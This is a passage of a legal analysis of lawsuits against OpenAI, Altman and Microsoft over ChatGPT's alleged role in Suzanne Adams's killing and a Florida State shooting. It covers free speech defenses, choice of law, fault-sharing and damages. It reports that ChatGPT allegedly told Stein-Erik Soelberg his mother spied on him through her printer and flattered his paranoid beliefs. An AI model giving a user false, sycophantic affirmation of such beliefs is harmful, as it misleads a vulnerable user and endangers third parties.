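The next ruling on these questions may come from the Florida State University litigation. As of early December, the court had apparently not yet ruled on OpenAI's September motion to dismiss or the widow's free speech argument reported by Law360.

OpenAI's public account of the Florida State shooting case suits a free speech defense. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on similar grounds, arguing that the gunman's questions were not obviously murderous and that ChatGPT responded with neutral information. Librarians and encyclopedias provide such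 information too. If a court held OpenAI liable for accurate answers of this kind, it would be hard to explain why a publisher should not also be liable.

The plaintiffs reply that ChatGPT also encouraged the gunman. Vandana Joshi's lawyers argue that Section 230 does not apply because the chatbot generates its own content, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. She also argues that the messages were alarming when read together. That argument is largely about what OpenAI should have noticed, so it depends more on OpenAI's duty and knowledge than on whether the answers were speech.

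A win for OpenAI in Florida might not help it much against Adams's estate. ChatGPT told Soelberg that his mother, Suzanne Adams, was using her printer to spy on him. There is no evidence that this was true, so OpenAI cannot defend the reply as an accurate fact that he could have found elsewhere.

### A broadcast or personal advice

The First Amendment defense may depend on whether the judge sees ChatGPT's alleged replies as more like a broadcast or like advice. A broadcaster sends everyone the same program without knowing who is watching, and cannot adjust it for one disturbed viewer. ChatGPT's replies were meant only for one man and used what he had told it about his fears and his family.

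The Supreme Court came close to drawing this distinction in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), where regulators tried to stop Christopher Lowe from publishing investment newsletters after he lost his registration as an adviser. The Court held that the law on investment advisers did not cover newsletters that gave all subscribers the same impersonal advice. In a separate opinion, Justice Byron White wrote that someone who takes a client's affairs in hand and exercises judgment for that client is practicing a profession, which the government can regulate more freely. Doctors likewise cannot usually escape a malpractice suit by arguing that their bad advice was speech.

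OpenAI would object that it is not its users' doctor or investment adviser, and its terms tell users not to rely on ChatGPT alone. That objection is fair for most conversations but less convincing for the mock medical report that ChatGPT allegedly gave Soelberg.

The subject of the replies also matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had falsely reported to five subscribers that a construction company had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court allowed damages without the extra proof it requires for speech on public issues, and the main opinion emphasized that the report was of purely private concern and went to very few people. An accusation that an 83-year-old woman is spying on her son contributes even less to public debate.

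Libel law also shows that a plaintiff does not always need to prove incitement. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person can recover damages for a false and damaging statement of fact if the speaker was at least negligent. *Gertz* does not directly apply here because Adams's estate is suing over her death, not her reputation. But if the Constitution allows courts to hold a speaker liable for negligently damaging a woman's reputation with a falsehood, it would be odd if it always barred liability when the same falsehood caused her death.

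California already allows some claims of this kind. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. Another district hired him, and he allegedly molested a 13-year-old student. The student had never seen the references, just as Adams never saw what ChatGPT wrote about her. The California Supreme Court held that the student could still sue the districts that wrote the references, because someone else had relied on them and put her in danger.

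*Randi W.* is a limited precedent for the estate. The court did not discuss the First Amendment, and it treated the districts' statements as dangerous because a sensible employer would rely on them. OpenAI can argue that no sensible person would believe ChatGPT about the printer. It won the Walters case in May 2025, when a Georgia judge ruled that it was not liable for the false text (Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors, and the journalist who received the text had quickly realized it was false. Soelberg allegedly believed what he read, which makes the harm more serious but does not show that his belief was reasonable.

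Treating every personal conversation as advice also has a real downside. If a friend had honestly told Soelberg that his mother seemed to be watching him, most people would not want a court to make the friend pay damages for her murder. Users also have an interest in talking freely about their relatives. But OpenAI can change how ChatGPT answers everyone, while a friend worried about saying the wrong thing can only keep quiet.

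The free speech defense is probably weakest for the alleged reply about the printer, which seems closer to bad personal advice than to a broadcast. The defense is stronger for comfort, praise or opinion, such as ChatGPT telling Soelberg that he was not crazy or that it loved him. A judge could dismiss claims based on those statements and still let the estate sue over a false statement of fact about his mother.

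## Who can recover, under which state's law, and how much

If Suzanne Adams's estate overcomes OpenAI's defenses, jurors will have to put a value on her death and decide how much of the blame belongs to her son. Whether California or Connecticut law applies could make the award several times larger or smaller. Under California law, OpenAI would pay only its own share of the largest part of the damages, while under Connecticut law it could have to pay nearly all of the damages.

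### The heirs and the executor

First County Bank is suing on behalf of Adams's relatives for wrongful death, and on behalf of her estate for what she suffered before she died. Only relatives covered by California's statute can recover for wrongful death, and the plaintiff has to prove that they are covered, as Advocate's *Wrongful death* explains. Section 377.60 in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Code of Civil Procedure* lists the surviving spouse, domestic partner and children, and the "issue of deceased children", which includes grandchildren whose own parent has died.

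Erik Soelberg, Adams's grandson and the killer's son, is the relative who has spoken publicly. In Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), he said the companies "have to answer for their decisions". His legal position is slightly awkward because his father was still alive when Adams died. OpenAI could argue that he was not then the child of a deceased child and so has no claim. A judge may be unwilling to let the order of the two deaths decide his claim, but California courts read the list of eligible relatives strictly. Any surviving child of Adams would qualify without difficulty.

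Relatives can recover for the support and companionship they lost, but not for their grief. Jurors would consider how long Adams was likely to live. An American woman of 83 can expect to live about seven more years, so the financial part of the claim is probably modest.

Adams's estate can claim for her own pain and fear only because the bank sued before 2026. California traditionally did not allow such damages once the injured person had died. According to DLA Piper (2026), a temporary law allowed them in suits filed from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. The bank filed about three weeks before the deadline, and Soelberg's estate filed two days before it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 29 (Laird)* (2025) analyzes a bill to make the change permanent, but the bill did not pass in time. Families who first sued in 2026, such as those from Tumbler Ridge, therefore cannot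 recover for a victim's suffering if California law governs. The bank still needs evidence, probably from the medical examiner, that Adams was conscious for some time during the attack.

### Why a killer cannot inherit from his victim

Adams lived in Connecticut, so Connecticut law decides who inherits from her. Section 45a-447 of the state's General Statutes prevents a murderer from inheriting from the victim. The rule normally requires a conviction, but if the killer is dead, someone with an interest in the estate can ask a court to find that he would probably have been found guilty.

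The court then treats the killer as if he had died before his victim, and his children can take his place. Erik Soelberg could therefore inherit from his grandmother even though his father could not. The same rule applies to a gift in a will, unless the will provides otherwise. Under section 250 of California's Probate Code, by contrast, the killer's descendants do not automatically receive what the will left to him.

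The rule may not apply to a killer who was legally insane, because such a killer is not guilty of murder. In *Estate of Ladd* (1979), a California appeals court let a mother inherit from the two sons she had killed while insane. Soelberg's estate could make a similar argument in Connecticut, and the evidence of psychosis in both suits would support it. If the argument succeeded and Adams's will had left him something, part of the money OpenAI paid to her estate could pass to his. Many wills prevent this by requiring a beneficiary to outlive the testator by a month or more, which Soelberg did not do. The terms of Adams's will are unclear from press coverage.

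Soelberg's estate can sue over his death without relying on any right to inherit from his mother, Adams. But an estate has to pay its debts before it pays heirs, and Adams's estate could be a creditor of Soelberg's because he killed her. Her estate might therefore receive some of the money from the federal suit.

### California or Connecticut law

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Soelberg used ChatGPT and killed his mother in Connecticut. When two states' laws might apply, California judges use what they call the governmental interest test:

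1. The judge asks whether the two states' laws differ on the particular issue.
2. If they do, the judge asks whether each state has a real interest in applying its own rule to these facts.
3. If both do, the judge applies the law of the state whose policy would suffer more if the other state's rule prevailed.

A judge applies the test to each issue separately, so California law could govern whether OpenAI is liable and Connecticut law could govern part of the damages. A party that wants Connecticut law has to ask for it and show that it differs from California's. Both estates have relied on California statutes, so California law will govern by default if nobody objects. The federal judge in the Soelberg estate suit has to use the same test, because federal courts follow the choice-of-law rules of the state they sit in.

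The second step can end the inquiry, as it did in *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974). A man from Mexico died in a car crash in California, and Mexican law would have limited his family's damages to about $2,000. The California Supreme Court applied California law because Mexico had no interest in limiting what California drivers owed a Mexican family.

Two later decisions by the same court favor the law of the place where people were harmed. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokerage staff in Atlanta recorded calls with California clients without telling them, which was legal in Georgia. The court applied California law but refused to award damages for past calls because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia law. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the court applied Oklahoma law to the claim of a man who had been exposed to asbestos there in 1957, even though he had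 lived in California for decades before he became ill.

Under these decisions, Connecticut has a good claim to decide how much its residents' estates recover. But California has a strong interest in how companies there design their products, and OpenAI can hardly claim to be surprised that its home state's law applies to it. California law therefore seems more likely to govern whether OpenAI's conduct was wrongful, but it is harder to predict which state's law will govern damages.

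### What Connecticut law would change

If ChatGPT is a product, the Connecticut Product Liability Act would replace the estate's separate negligence and strict liability claims with a single claim. Under section 52-572n, the claimant does not need to have bought the product or had a contract with the seller, so the Act covers bystanders, as *Elmore* does in California. If ChatGPT is a service, the Act does not apply, and the estate would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

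Connecticut also measures the loss differently from California. Under section 52-555, the executor sues for the harm to the victim, including her pain before death and the loss of her ability to enjoy the rest of her life. Under California law, the estate recovers nothing for those lost years, but qualifying relatives can recover for losing her company. An adult grandson cannot recover for that loss in Connecticut.

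| Issue | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander's product claim | Allowed | Allowed by statute |
| Pain before death | Allowed, because the bank sued before 2026 | Allowed |
| Lost enjoyment of life | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Relatives' loss of her company | Allowed for those on the statutory list | Not for adult grandchildren |
| Punitive damages in a product claim | No fixed cap; requires malice, oppression or fraud | At most twice the compensation; requires reckless disregard for safety |
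| Effect of Soelberg's fault on what OpenAI owes | Reduces non-economic damages | Usually none |

### Sharing the blame with a dead killer

California voters approved Proposition 51, now section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, in 1986 after complaints that wealthy defendants were paying for harm that was mostly someone else's fault. A defendant can still be required to pay all of the economic damages, such as funeral costs and lost financial support. But liability for non-economic damages, such as pain and the loss of a relative's company, is "several only and shall not be joint", so each defendant pays only for its own percentage of fault.

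OpenAI can ask jurors to assign a percentage of the fault to Soelberg even though he is dead and his estate is not a defendant in the Adams suit. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant's share depends on everyone's fault, including that of an employer the injured worker could not sue.

The fact that Soelberg acted deliberately also doesn't change how non-economic damages are divided. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's parking lot. Jurors put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker, 20 percent on the bar and 5 percent on the customer, and the bar owed only its 20 percent of the non-economic damages. The appeals court saw no sense in making a careless defendant pay more because the other wrongdoer had behaved worse.

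Suppose, with invented figures, that jurors put Adams's economic losses at $200,000 and the non-economic losses at $10 million, and find OpenAI 20 percent at fault and Soelberg 80 percent. OpenAI would owe the full $200,000 plus 20 percent of the $10 million, for a total of $2.2 million. The bank would have to seek the remaining $8 million from Soelberg's estate.

| OpenAI's share of fault | Economic damages | Non-economic damages | OpenAI owes |
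|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| 40% | $200,000 | $4 million | $4.2 million |
| 60% | $200,000 | $6 million | $6.2 million |

Each percentage point is worth $100,000, so the two sides would fight over the split. OpenAI has the burden of proving Soelberg's fault, which is easy because he killed his mother. The estate could argue that a man with severe psychosis deserves less blame than a sane attacker, and that OpenAI profited from the conversations that set him against her. But the jury cannot disregard Soelberg's own fault. In *Scott v. County of Los Angeles* (1994), a jury assigned 99 percent of the blame for a child's injuries to a county and its social worker, and 1 percent to the grandmother who had deliberately inflicted them. An appeals court found that division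 indefensible.

A user's estate would recover slightly less on the same figures, because the user's own fault reduces the economic damages too. If Soelberg's death had caused identical losses, his estate would receive 20 percent of the whole $10.2 million, or $2.04 million, assuming the court let it recover.

Proposition 51 probably applies to the strict liability claim as well. California courts have compared a manufacturer's responsibility with other people's fault since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Under the exception in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), companies that helped sell the same defective product cannot divide the non-economic damages among themselves. If OpenAI and Microsoft were both liable for helping to sell GPT-4o, either could have to pay their entire joint share. Soelberg did not help sell ChatGPT, so the exception would not apply to his share.

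Connecticut law would be much harsher on OpenAI. In a product case, section 52-572o makes each liable party responsible for the whole award. In an ordinary negligence case, section 52-572h prevents a careless defendant from reducing what it owes by blaming someone who acted intentionally. Legislators added that rule in 1999, a year after the Connecticut Supreme Court allowed such a reduction in *Bhinder v. Sun Co.*, a suit over the shooting of a store clerk. If the total were still $10.2 million, OpenAI would owe all of it, whatever its share of the fault. It could try to recover some of it from Soelberg's estate.

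Adams's estate therefore has a good reason to ask for Connecticut's rule on dividing fault. OpenAI would answer that Californians passed Proposition 51 to protect defendants like itself, and that under *Hurtado* a state has an interest in limiting damages when the defendant is local. A judge might also refuse to apply that rule without the rest of Connecticut's product liability law, including its cap on punitive damages. But Connecticut also has an interest in compensating the estate of a woman killed at home, so I don't expect either side to win this argument easily.

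### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are available only through the survival claim, unless a court has convicted the defendant of a felony for the killing, in which case California's wrongful death law also allows them. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 377.34* lets an estate recover the punitive damages that the dead person could have won had she lived.

To recover punitive damages under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, the estate must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than applies to the rest of its case. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the estate can prove it without showing that OpenAI wanted anyone hurt. The estate must also show that an officer, director or senior manager took part in the misconduct or knowingly approved it.

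*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows the kind of evidence required. Another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind, and the fire that followed killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger. Ford's managers had seen crash tests showing that the fuel tank was vulnerable and had decided against inexpensive design fixes. An appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for the passenger but none for Gray's heirs, who were suing for wrongful death.

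Nothing made public about OpenAI is as damaging as those crash tests. The company's account of the sycophantic update shows that it knew about a safety problem but withdrew the update within days. The estate would need something like an internal warning that GPT-4o was turning unstable users against real people, and proof that a senior manager read it and left the model unchanged.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If $2 million of the hypothetical $10 million was for Adams's own suffering, OpenAI's 20 percent share would be $400,000. Nine times that is $3.6 million, more than the $2.2 million OpenAI would owe in total compensation. A court might allow more if it also counted the harm of the death itself. In *Rufo v. Simpson* (2001),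 a California appeals court upheld $25 million in punitive damages against O. J. Simpson, although the two victims' estates had claimed only minor property losses.

### The claims against Altman and Microsoft

Sam Altman is not liable for OpenAI's wrongs just because he runs the company. The estate has to prove that he personally directed or took part in the wrongful conduct, or knew of a danger under his control and carelessly failed to act. The California Supreme Court applied that rule in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), when it let a resident sue the directors of her condominium association personally after an intruder attacked her. The directors had ordered her to disconnect her outdoor lights, even though they knew about crime in the complex.

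The allegation that Altman overrode his safety team is the kind of claim this rule requires, but proving it would take emails, meeting records or testimony from people who objected. Their objections would also have to concern how ChatGPT answered users like Soelberg, not only catastrophic misuse. Strict liability is a poor fit for Altman because OpenAI, not its chief executive, supplied ChatGPT.

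The claim against Altman may add little money, because OpenAI would normally be liable for what he did as its chief executive. It could still help the estate get his testimony. California courts often protect top executives from questioning unless they have personal knowledge that nobody else has, and such knowledge is easier to show in a suit about Altman's own decisions. The estate also needs to show that a senior manager was involved to get punitive damages, and Altman's role could meet that requirement.

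Microsoft's connection to GPT-4o is less direct. In *Bay Summit v. Shell Oil* (1996), a California appeals court said a company that neither made nor sold a product can be strictly liable for it only if the company benefited financially from the sales, played a necessary part in bringing the product to market and had substantial influence over how others made or distributed it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied computing power, so the estate has a plausible case on the first two requirements, but influence over the release is harder to prove.

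The public evidence on that point is thin. OpenAI thanked Microsoft teams "for their partnership on safe deployment" in its system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model's safety tests (Insurance Journal, 2025). *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that the companies had a joint board to review the safety of new models. Minutes showing that the board could block GPT-4o and approved it despite the shortened tests would greatly strengthen the claim. The thank-you and Microsoft's investment would not be enough. For negligence, the estate would also have to show that Microsoft's approval helped create the danger to Adams, since Microsoft had no closer a relationship with her than OpenAI did.

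### The order for safeguards

Adams's estate also wants a court to order OpenAI to install safeguards. The Unfair Competition Law allows such orders, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. Adams never paid for ChatGPT. Her estate might point to funeral costs, though OpenAI would say that these resulted from a personal injury, not an unfair business practice. Soelberg's estate has an easier argument if he paid for a subscription.

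An order would also have to prevent future harm. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the estate would need evidence that its newer models still endorse paranoid beliefs about real people. A judge could not just order OpenAI to make ChatGPT safe, because the company would not know when it had complied. An order to test each new model for this behavior would be easier to enforce, and it would raise fewer free speech problems than an order dictating what ChatGPT may say about a user's relatives.

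Jane Doe got a quick order in April 2026 because she was alive, said she was in immediate danger and asked the court to act on a single account. OpenAI said it had suspended that account on 8 April, the day before she sued. The judge also gave the company until 17 April to hand the user's chat logs to Doe's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government. This part of the order is useful to Adams's estate because Adams, like Doe, was not the account holder.

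Even if the estate cannot show that it lost money or property, California's attorney general could seek an order against OpenAI under the same law, which does not require public prosecutors to show such a loss.
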